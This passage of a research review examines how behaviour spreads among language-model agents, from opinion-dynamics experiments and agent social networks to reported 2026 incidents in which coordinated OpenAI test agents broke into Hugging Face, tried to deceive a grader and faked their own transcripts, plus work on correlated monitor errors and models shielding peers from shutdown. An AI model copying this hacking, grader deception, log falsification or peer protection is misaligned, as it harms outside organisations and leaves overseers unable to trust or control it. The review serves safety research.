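A group of agents can also match the overall behaviour of a human group even when the individual agents don't behave like people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had hundreds of agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network, using the networks and payoffs of an earlier experiment with people. Of nine models, they chose the one whose overall cooperation came closest to the human level. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

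The individual agents behaved differently from people. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation between individuals of 17 percentage points, while the agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. Among agents that had just defected, the relationship between their neighbours' cooperation and their own was also the reverse of that in people.

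A match in the total therefore does not show that agents follow the rule people follow.

### What uniform groups leave untested

De Marzo and colleagues and Flint and colleagues ran each of their simulated societies on a single model, so their results cannot show whether agents would follow others less if those others ran on a different model. *Indirect tipping* (2026), another naming-game study of how groups change their conventions, also used a single model in each society.

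Mixed groups might behave differently even if agents ignored who their peers were. In the worked example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, a group of 50 could get stuck. If ten of its agents instead ran on a model with the same leaning but a β of only 0.5, the formula predicts that the group would always recover, because those ten would follow the majority too weakly to sustain the stuck state. De Marzo and colleagues found large differences in conformity between models but did not test this prediction.

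Uniform groups can still show whether agents listen more to peers who agree with them. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. In some runs, each agent chose which peers to take seriously and heard only those. The researchers measured how much further, on average, an agent's opinion was from the opinions of peers it ignored than from those of peers it chose. A positive figure means agents favoured like-minded peers.

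Other groups had no discussion, and their agents only answered the same survey repeatedly. Opinions ranged from −1 to 1, and every group started with a standard deviation of 0.47.

| Model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread when all heard all | Preference for like-minded peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | +0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
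| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Only some models preferred to hear from like-minded peers. Agents running on GPT-4.1 had a strong preference, and their groups stayed more divided when the agents could choose whom to hear from. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 showed essentially no such preference.

Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without discussion as with it, so their agreement was not contagion. They drifted the same way because they shared a model. In another test, the researchers gave agents firm opposing positions. All the Claude Opus 5 agents kept their positions without discussion, but only 60% did with discussion, so their peers probably did influence them.

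The few groups in this research that mix different models show that some models have more influence than others. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) put five different models in one discussion and found that their influence was very unequal. But each model had only one agent, so the experiment couldn't show whether agents favour peers running the same model.

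In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest mixed test, a version of the naming game with meaningless five-letter words. Each group had eight agents from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers filled every agent's memory with a word unique to its model, and the word the group settled on showed which model had the most influence.

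In all seven families tested, the strongest model's word won most often. When two models competed, the larger model's word won between 67% and 83% of the time, depending on the family. In a group of three models of similar size from different families or generations, the models' words won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which was too even to identify a leader.

The researchers attribute the strong models' success to consistency. Suppose 12 of the 20 words in an agent's memory are its own model's word. An agent that mirrored its memory would say that word 60% of the time. Larger models tend to say the most common word in their memory more often than its share of the memory, so they stick to their starting word for longer and expose the other agents to it more.

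De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tend to follow the majority more closely, whereas in the naming game larger models lead. Models amplify whatever is most common in the text they read, which helps to reconcile these seemingly conflicting findings. De Marzo and colleagues' agents read only other agents' opinions, so amplification made them conform. In the mixed naming game, an agent's memory starts out full of its own model's word, so the same tendency makes it keep using that word.

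Even this experiment could not show whether agents prefer to copy agents that run on the same model, because they had no way to favour a similar speaker. An agent's memory included the words it had heard but not who said them, and its instructions contained no information about the other agents. The strongest model's word spread because its agents repeated it more consistently.

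## Observed cases: agent social networks and the 2026 OpenAI incident

Some large groups of agents have formed outside experiments, on public websites and, in one case, during a company's internal tests. Records of these groups cover far more agents than most simulations do. But nobody randomly assigned which peers each agent would see, so a pattern in these records usually has several possible causes.

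### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network much like X on which every user is a language-model agent. A person creates an agent by writing a short description of its personality, called a backstory. The agent then runs by itself, repeatedly choosing actions such as posting, replying, and following or unfollowing other agents, and it keeps a memory of its actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 of these agents made between April 2023 and May 2024.

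To measure how alike two agents were, the study used a program that turns each post into 384 numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The study then averaged these numbers over each agent's posts and compared the averages. Agents in the same cluster of follow links were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different clusters.

Either homophily or influence could produce that figure, so Hashemi and Macy tested for each separately. They tested for homophily by measuring how similar two agents were when one began following the other, before the link could have had any effect. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent as a random one. They tested for influence by tracking similarity as links aged, and it grew about sixfold in a year. Similarity also grew among the 4,805 agents without a backstory, so matching backstories cannot be the whole explanation.

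The evidence for homophily is fairly strong, but the evidence for influence is much weaker, because linked agents would also grow more alike if all agents on the site were converging. Suppose the similarity of linked pairs rose from 0.10 to 0.60 over a year while that of unlinked pairs rose from 0.05 to 0.55. Linked pairs would have become six times as similar, but both groups would have risen by 0.50, so the links would have contributed nothing to the increase. Hashemi and Macy's main analysis follows only linked pairs, so it cannot rule this out. They also found that software for detecting AI-written text recognised the agents' posts more easily over time, which could mean that the whole site was drifting towards one style.

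The underlying models are another possible cause. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), a second study of Chirper.ai, the site ran its agents on a pool of models. Two agents on the same model may write alike without reading each other, and a change in the pool could shift many agents' writing at once. Unfollowing could also matter, because the links that last a year may be those between agents that were most alike to begin with. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

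They also tested whether an agent's neighbours help predict its opinions. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions to the agent's backstory raised the accuracy score for predicting its attitude to humans from 80.1 to 83.3 out of 100, and for its political leaning from 64.2 to 69.2. But neighbours would improve the prediction just as well if agents had chosen to follow others who already agreed with them.

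Toxic language is the closest thing to misaligned behaviour in these data. About 31% of agents posted something that an automatic classifier rated as toxic, but these agents were only slightly more likely to be linked to one another than chance would predict. The network scored 0.064 on a scale where 0 means that links are unrelated to toxicity and 1 means that toxic agents link only to other toxic agents and non-toxic agents only to other non-toxic agents. Two human networks scored 0.125 and 0.150. If agents mainly picked up toxic language from the accounts they followed, toxic agents should cluster more than this. The result does not rule out spread through trending posts, which agents can see without following the author.

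Of the agents that had posted something toxic, 80% got slightly more likes, views and comments on their non-toxic posts. An agent that copied whatever seemed popular would therefore usually have had little reason to copy the toxic posts.

### Moltbook and the people behind its accounts

Moltbook, another social network for AI agents, drew wide press coverage in February 2026. Meta bought it the following month, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

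The clearest negative result about peer influence comes from this site. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents posted and replied often but hardly adapted to one another, a pattern it calls "interaction without influence". Agents ignored the community's feedback and did not react to the agents they talked to. An agent's topics over time seemed to depend on its model or initial instructions. No agent gained lasting influence, and no post became a trend across the site.

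Other research suggests one reason for this. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites Williams and Ferdinand's finding that nearly all active agents became connected within a day but returned one another's attention far less often than users of Reddit or Bluesky do. The agents were mostly broadcasting. It also cites an analysis by Jiang and colleagues of 44,000 posts, of which 27% were harmful. Harmful posts were more common in some subjects, especially governance. Agents that wrote about the same subject could have produced that pattern without copying one another.

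The findings from the two sites conflict less than they seem to. On Chirper.ai, Hashemi and Macy measured slow changes between linked agents over a year. The Moltbook study, which appeared in the month the site became widely known, looked for reactions to particular partners and to feedback. Weak influence could take months to show. The growing similarity on Chirper.ai may also have had little to do with influence.

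Human control of accounts makes the Moltbook data harder to interpret. In February 2026 the security firm Wiz reported on an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of API keys, the codes that let software act for an account, and described the site as one that "any human can control". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites that report along with *The Moltbook Illusion*, an attempt to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour. If one person directs 20 accounts to promote the same idea, the record will look as if the idea spread rapidly among 20 agents. Mukherjee and colleagues found that coordinated activity on the site came in concentrated bursts. A few people directing many accounts could produce this pattern, but so could agents running on the same schedule.

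People steering agents' accounts would be more likely to create false signs of contagion than to hide real ones, so human control is a greater concern for studies that find a link between agents' posts than for studies that find no influence. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), which examines how emotional tone spreads on Moltbook and among people, warns that replies show association in a conversation rather than causal intent.

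### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents on these sites mostly wrote posts, so they had little opportunity to break a rule while working on a task. OpenAI's agents had that opportunity in July 2026, when the company was testing tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must attack a practice program through one specified weakness. The agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs cannot be attacked in the specified way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

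Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents were using the location as a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had taken part. They soon worked out how to obtain flags without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they spent much of their effort learning about the grader and deceiving it.

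Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents hoped to find information about the grader there. Attempts to get in began on 10 July, and about 20% of the agents on the board were involved before the first reported success. Early the next morning, an agent reported that it had extracted data from the company's servers, and another agent confirmed it. Participation rose steeply within about an hour and a half, and the busiest hour for joining came some two hours later. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, some only briefly. Agents that discovered the board during the attack joined in very quickly.

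About 700 agents took part, roughly 95% of them running on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. Many agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag they already had.

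### What the agents wrote about their peers

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
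| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The table also has no category for agents that joined because others were already taking part, so it cannot show how common imitation was. At least one agent gave that reason. It recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Vaid proposed this inference, that peers' behaviour implies permission, as one explanation for copied cheating.

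More often, agents influenced one another by making requests or giving instructions. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems stopped because its user had not authorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, so it was following what it took to be an order rather than copying behaviour it had observed.

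Coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments for the group, even though these experiments would probably make the agents fail their own tasks. One agent was reluctant to give up its remaining time, but others reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of agents from the same problem. Its reasoning suggests that it agreed. Laurmaa, by contrast, had found that a leading model became less likely to break a rule when its teammates argued for breaking it. The OpenAI agents may have been easier to persuade because many of them already believed that they had no honest way to pass.

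OpenAI quotes some agents that saw the attack on the board, called it unethical and left, but does not report how many did. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked for consent, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. The agent that objected was using a computer the group had broken into, and Wijk and colleagues think it probably took part in the attack. Peers could therefore restrain an agent as well as encourage it, at least on a particular tactic.

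No agent reported the attack to a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting anyone to what other agents were doing.

### Agents looking for their duplicates

Because many agents had the same tasks, they could look for others in exactly their position. They called these agents "exact duplicates" and formed teams with them to solve the shared task or cheat on it. Some put a task number in their names, which made it easier for duplicates to find them.

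The agent that founded the board was running low on budget when a newcomer introduced itself as a duplicate with much more budget left. The founder wrote in its reasoning, "We should respond with notes, collaborate", and passed on a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents and for a while sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

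This shows that similarity affected whom agents sought out. An obvious reason is that a duplicate's notes concern the same program and the same obstacle, so an agent can use them straight away. An agent would make the same choice even if it had no particular liking for its own kind. Sharing a model may also have helped agents understand each other's messages. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense alone, and suggest this was because they were the same or similar AIs working on the same or similar tasks.

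But the attack spread well beyond teams of duplicates. Within a day, dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks were working together on ways to cheat that would help them all. They were all still seeking a passing score from what they believed was the same grader, so one agent's discovery could help almost any other.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agents provide the record's only evidence of how agents responded to peers that mostly ran on a different model. Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for contact with the board, but only about 5% of the attackers, or some 35 agents. These figures suggest that roughly 30% of the Sol agents joined the attack, compared with roughly 60% of those running on the internal model. Similarity-based imitation would produce such a gap, but so would a difference in temperament, because OpenAI had trained the internal model to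 be highly persistent. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the two counts rest on different methods.

### Why so many joined

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The first two could have led many agents to misbehave even if the agents had never communicated.

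Whether a task had been solved before clearly mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that agents were more likely to take part the longer they could spend reasoning. When the company later tested how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and standing instructions that customers get. The agents' shared instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail, so they did not invite cheating.

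Training had also prepared the agents to work together. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange messages through an official tool. During the internal model's training, agents sometimes found unofficial ways to communicate without it, and training reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run that contributed to the model, unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

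An accident helps to separate this habit from copying within a session. An earlier message board had existed since May, but OpenAI erased it in early July while repairing the damaged system that hosted it. Agents started afterwards had no old messages to read, yet some of them created a new board within about a day. Roughly five hours later, the founder of the main board created another without knowing about the first. These agents had no visible example to copy, but they shared a model trained partly while the earlier board was in use, and they faced the same problem of an impossible task.

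Selection makes the 90% figure less striking. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, and concludes that the strength of the spread is not yet clear. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, at the low end of "tens of thousands", only 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. Suppose only those 6% were willing to cheat, each would take up any promising way to do so 90% of the time, and only such agents searched widely enough to find the board. Then 90% of the agents on the board would join the attack, even if no agent's example made another more willing.

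However, selection cannot explain the timing, because the agents on the board were willing to cheat on 10 July, when most were not yet attacking Hugging Face. Looking for a way round a test is also a lesser violation than breaking into another company's servers, so an agent's presence on the board does not show that it would have done both.

On 11 July, agents learned that the attack could work, which gave an agent that wanted to cheat a reason to switch, whether or not others were doing so. Other events on the board also suggest that agents followed useful information. When the investigators ranked posts by how strongly readers reacted, a package of working code came first. At least three agents seem to have found their own ways to falsify parts of their transcripts, but the method that spread came later and was published with code that others could run. About 7% of the agents studied eventually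 used such techniques.

Failure discouraged copying. One agent volunteered to provoke a crash that might have reset its system, and promised to report back. When it went silent, others warned against repeating the attempt, and agents became more cautious about such attacks. The agent that coordinated hundreds of others also seemed to lose interest in the Hugging Face attack after the searches it ordered found nothing useful, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

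Useful information could pass to a different model even after the agents that found it had gone. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to the company's systems. They could use it without knowing how many agents had taken part in the earlier attack.

These findings make a combination of causes more plausible than imitation alone. Impossible tasks and persistence led agents to the board, training made them ready to cooperate, and news of a breakthrough gave them a common project. Seeing their peers take part probably helped some agents set aside their doubts, as it evidently did for the agent that wrote "peers doing it". The record does not show how many would have held back otherwise.

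### The missing comparison group

To estimate how much seeing peers attack influenced the agents, an investigator would need to know what the same agents would have done otherwise. The tens of thousands of agents that never found the board are a poor comparison group, because they had more solvable tasks and, in many cases, less time to reason. If few of them attacked anyone, their tasks could be the reason.

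OpenAI's records may allow a better comparison. The company started further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, so some agents with the same model, task and budget probably reached the board before the breakthrough and others after it. The starting time did not depend on how inclined an agent was to cheat. But the later agents found both better information and more participants, so this comparison would measure the effect of the whole board. Separating the effect of the information from that of the participation would require an experiment in which some agents read about the breakthrough with every sign of other agents' participation removed.

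A detailed record can still establish influence in particular cases. On 9 July, an agent on the board set up a personal inbox for replies, but no one used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first. Some hours after that, a third agent inspected an inbox only minutes old, wrote that it would use "this new convention" and created its own. The agents' reasoning shows that at least one inbox was probably invented independently and another was copied. From the messages alone, all of them would look like the spread of one idea.

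This method works less well for motives than for techniques. An agent that copies a format will often mention where it saw it, but one that finds an attack more acceptable because hundreds of others have joined may not write that down. In Laurmaa's experiment, the agent broke the rule more often after its teammates did, yet never cited a teammate as the reason. Counting the agents that mention peers could therefore underestimate peer influence. It could also overestimate it if agents cite peers to justify something they would have done anyway.

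### Mythos 5 and the instructions it left behind

A smaller case later in July 2026 involved both contact between agents and misbehaviour that arose independently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers linked all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", so they are not independent cases.

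In one run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of an account it had created so that other agents taking the same test could use it. It later left instructions for working together. According to TechSpot, later agents found and followed them. This shows contact between runs that should have been separate. But the case is weak evidence that the later agents would copy a peer that hadn't asked them to, because they had been directly invited.

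Other runs behaved similarly without contact. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently used the same technique to make their attack tools reachable from the internet, and that GPT-5.6 Sol also used it. Seen alone, this recurrence could be mistaken for the technique spreading from agent to agent.

Anthropic has also examined cybersecurity incidents in which its models took unauthorised action. Each involved a single instance of Claude that never tried to coordinate with another agent. Mythos 5 was one of the models, so at least some of its misbehaviour can be explained without peer influence.

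## Detecting the spread of a behaviour among agents

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to reconstruct what each agent had read and had no comparison group. Operators can avoid both problems by recording the necessary data from the start. They can also test how agents behave in groups before deploying them.

### What to record

To see whether a behaviour is spreading, an operator needs to know whose output each agent read, when it read it, and what it did next. A log of sent messages is not enough, because the recipient may never open them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates three events that are easy to confuse: one agent starts a behaviour unprompted, another reads about it, and that second agent acts on what it read.

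The record also has to cover channels that nobody set up on purpose. Wu and colleagues audited 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents. In one, two containers (closed-off environments in which agents run programs) joined the same network by default, and the researchers could read a file in one from the other. Another set-up prevented this by giving each run its own network. Text can also travel between agents with no technical connection. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), planted instructions passed between personal assistants through documents their users exchanged, in chains of up to eight steps.

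Agents should not be able to alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the log of some of their own actions. Most transcripts also lacked some activity, and the team had to estimate when actions took place. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Wu and colleagues had an easier task in their experiments because they counted violations from a ledger that the agents could not edit.

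Beliefs and goals are harder to log than actions. Papadopoulos and colleagues used agents' memory files to judge whether they had adopted an ideology, after finding that judging the whole session or questioning agents afterwards gave noisy results. This method misses any agent that adopts an idea without writing it down.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed agents

In a hypothetical use of such a record, 25 agents in one batch hardcode an answer, and a new batch of 400 agents then starts work. The new agents cannot see one another's work, but 120 of them each open a file written by one of the 25 before finishing their own job. Half of the 400 have a job with a broken test, and the other half have sound tests and no reason to cheat.

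| Job (invented counts) | Read a violation | Of these, hardcoded | Did not read one | Of these, hardcoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken test | 100 | 45 (45%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Sound tests | 20 | 0 (0%) | 180 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 120 | 45 (38%) | 280 | 30 (11%) |

Among agents with a broken test, those that read a violation had a hardcoding rate 15 percentage points higher than those that didn't. The difference in the bottom row is larger, at 27 points, because agents with a broken test were five times as likely to open one of the files. They may have been stuck and looking for help. Reading therefore accounts for about 15 of the 45 violations, and the other 30 would have happened anyway.

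The reproduction number is the number of extra violations per original violator. Here it is 15/25 = 0.6, so the behaviour should die out. Attributing all 45 violations to the files would give 45/25 = 1.8. Using the 11% in the bottom row as the baseline would give about 32 extra violations and a reproduction number of 1.3. Both results are above 1, so either mistake would wrongly suggest that the behaviour is growing.

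The estimate is also imprecise. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the reproduction number could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1. An operator who needed to know whether it was above 1 would have to observe more agents.

Comparisons between agents with the same job can still be biased. Agents that run for longer open more files and have more time to cheat, so researchers should compare each agent that reads a violation with agents that had been running equally long without reading one. An agent that cheats before reading a violation belongs in the unexposed group. Violations near the end of a log will seem to lead to few others, because the agents that read them have not finished running. The most reliable approach is to hide some files from randomly chosen agents, so that chance determines which agents are exposed.

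A cruder method needs only the number of agents showing the behaviour over time. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted standard epidemic models to the spread of alarm in a simulated evacuation. In one model, agents who calm down can become alarmed again, and the share of alarmed agents settles at 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number. If that share were 40%, R would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Alarm needed no critical mass to spread, which is consistent with simple contagion.

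Fitting an epidemic model is reasonable when researchers have planted the first case and know that agents can influence one another. With an ordinary log, the method assumes that agents influence one another, which is what needs testing. Isolated agents that start in waves also produce a rising curve, and an epidemic model may fit it well.

### Testing groups before deployment

Vaid argues that developers should test models in settings where agents can see one another's graded work. In his results, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra when no peer's accepted cheat was visible, but more often when one was. A developer who compared the models only in the first condition would have chosen gpt-4.1, the model more likely to cheat in a team where cheating had begun.

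Such tests are rare. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. One was a set of basic tests of what Claude Opus 5 could do in a group, and the other was a simulated business competition.

Wu and colleagues measured how readily agents continue harmful work already under way. They gave each agent a record that ended just before a prohibited action and told it to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out the action in 40–95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0–5% when they had an ordinary task. These rates were also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user asked for the same harmful act directly. But the record was presented as the agent's own earlier work, so the rates may not apply to agents that read a peer's file.

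A result like this provides only one part of a reproduction number. That number also depends on how many other agents each affected agent hands its work to, and on how quickly affected agents recover or an operator stops them. A test of single agents cannot measure either factor, because both depend on the deployment.

Developers can also measure how strongly a model follows the majority and which way it leans. In the formula of De Marzo and colleagues, two measurements are enough. If P is the probability that an agent picks an option and m is the majority for that option,

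ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2β(m + h).

Suppose an agent picks the option 69% of the time in an evenly split group (m = 0) and 8% of the time when 90% of its peers oppose it (m = −0.8). The left side of the equation is 0.80 in the first case and −2.44 in the second. Solving the two equations gives a conformity β of about 2 and a leaning h of about 0.2. As described earlier, a group with these values can get stuck on the option it leans against.

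These values may not hold in a group of a different size. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, most models followed the majority less strongly as groups grew. The number of peers an agent can see also matters. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

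Baumann and Starnini measured a single agent's responses by asking it the same question 200 times for each combination of number of contacts and number of sharers. Predictions based on the answers closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely. Predictions that averaged over the number of contacts usually overstated the spread.

Asking an agent only once whether it would share underestimates how often agents end up sharing, because an agent gets another chance each time another of its contacts shares. If an agent that has not yet shared does so with probability 5% after one contact shares, 10% after a second and 20% after a third, the probability that it shares at some point is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 32%.

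The test closely predicted the simulation, but under conditions that made prediction easier. The agents ran on one small model, had no memory, and received the same prompt in both. Agents that remember earlier work and use tools will be harder to predict. The results still support testing an agent while it can see about as many peers as it will in use.

### What agents write about their peers

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent's reasoning reveals a peer's influence. In Check Point's folder test, Laurmaa reports more than 400 violations in which the agent never cited a teammate as a reason. Yet the violation rate more than doubled as more teammates broke the rule, so more than half of the violations in the last condition were due to the teammates' behaviour.

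Vaid's agents, by contrast, often mentioned the team's record. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Some of OpenAI's agents gave their peers' participation or needs as a reason to join the attack.

These findings are compatible because the agents had different things to cite. Vaid's agents could cite a decision by the system that graded their work, which sounds like a legitimate reason. The teammates in the folder test had no authority to lift the restriction, so mentioning them would not have justified opening the folder. OpenAI's agents were openly working together, so they had reason to discuss their peers whether or not they were imitating them. The material also differed. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' private reasoning, while Laurmaa refers to the agent's own logs.

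An agent may also cite a peer that didn't influence it. In Vaid's experiment, gpt-5.6-luna cheated often enough without seeing an accepted cheat that nearly half of the agents that cheated after seeing one would probably have done so anyway, whatever reason they gave. Vaid notes that written reasoning can omit the real causes of behaviour, and puts more weight on experiments that changed only the label on a cheat.

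Data on exposure are safer evidence than agents' own accounts because they do not depend on an agent knowing or admitting what influenced it. They also remain useful if training changes what agents write. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but hid its intention. Penalising agents for mentioning peers could likewise stop them from mentioning peers without stopping the influence.

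### Monitors that resemble the agents they watch

Large groups of agents produce far more text than people can read, so operators often use another language model to look for violations. If the monitor resembles the agents, it may share their mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' answers without giving the judges an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model 67%.

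Shared errors would explain this, because a judge that would make the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed somewhat more, but accurate models from different developers also shared errors.

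Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a separate group of ten judges built from smaller open models, the correlation was 0.21, which made the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent judges.

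None of these studies tested how well models detect rule-breaking by agents. But if monitors' errors are similarly correlated, adding a second monitor will help less than expected. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations, both would miss the same violation 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but about 6% of the time (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9) if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

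Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, but that may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from a single provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

Combining models of different ability helped more. The errors of frontier judges and smaller open judges were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different providers. A weaker monitor may therefore be more useful for flagging cases to review than as an equal vote.

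A monitor might also recognise a violation and choose not to report it. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models had to evaluate another model or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would have led to the other model's shutdown. Several models acted to prevent the shutdown without being instructed to. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, points out that the original experiments did not show whether models would protect a human in the same way, so the behaviour may not be a preference for other AI systems.

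Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and other agents on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that these analysts often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing "uncritically", which may have made the reviewed agents' motives look better than they were. The investigators did not catch the analysts lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

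The findings about motives are the most vulnerable to this problem because they rest on the analysts' largely unchecked classifications. Spot checks help, but the analysts wrote more than a thousand pages and chose many of the excerpts that people read. Wijk and colleagues still think a similar investigation in six days would have been impossible without AI.

### Influence without visible content

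A monitor that searches messages for forbidden content will miss a trait that spreads through messages without that content. In the "Thought Virus" experiment, a preference for lions passed along a chain of agents that wrote about a number and almost never mentioned the animal, so a filter searching for lions would have found almost nothing. Blocking all talk of numbers would stop ordinary work, and a narrower filter would need a list of which numbers affect which model.

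The operator would have to test the agents' behaviour instead, and even then the effect can be hard to detect. The sixth agent in the chain named lions in less than 1% of its answers, so an operator who asked it 100 questions would probably have missed the effect, and one who asked only about politics would have learned nothing about its answers on animals.

Exposure records help even when every message in a channel looks harmless. An operator could cut a random selection of agents off from that channel and compare their behaviour with that of the agents still reading it. A difference would show that something in the channel was affecting its readers.

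## Limiting the spread of a behaviour among agents

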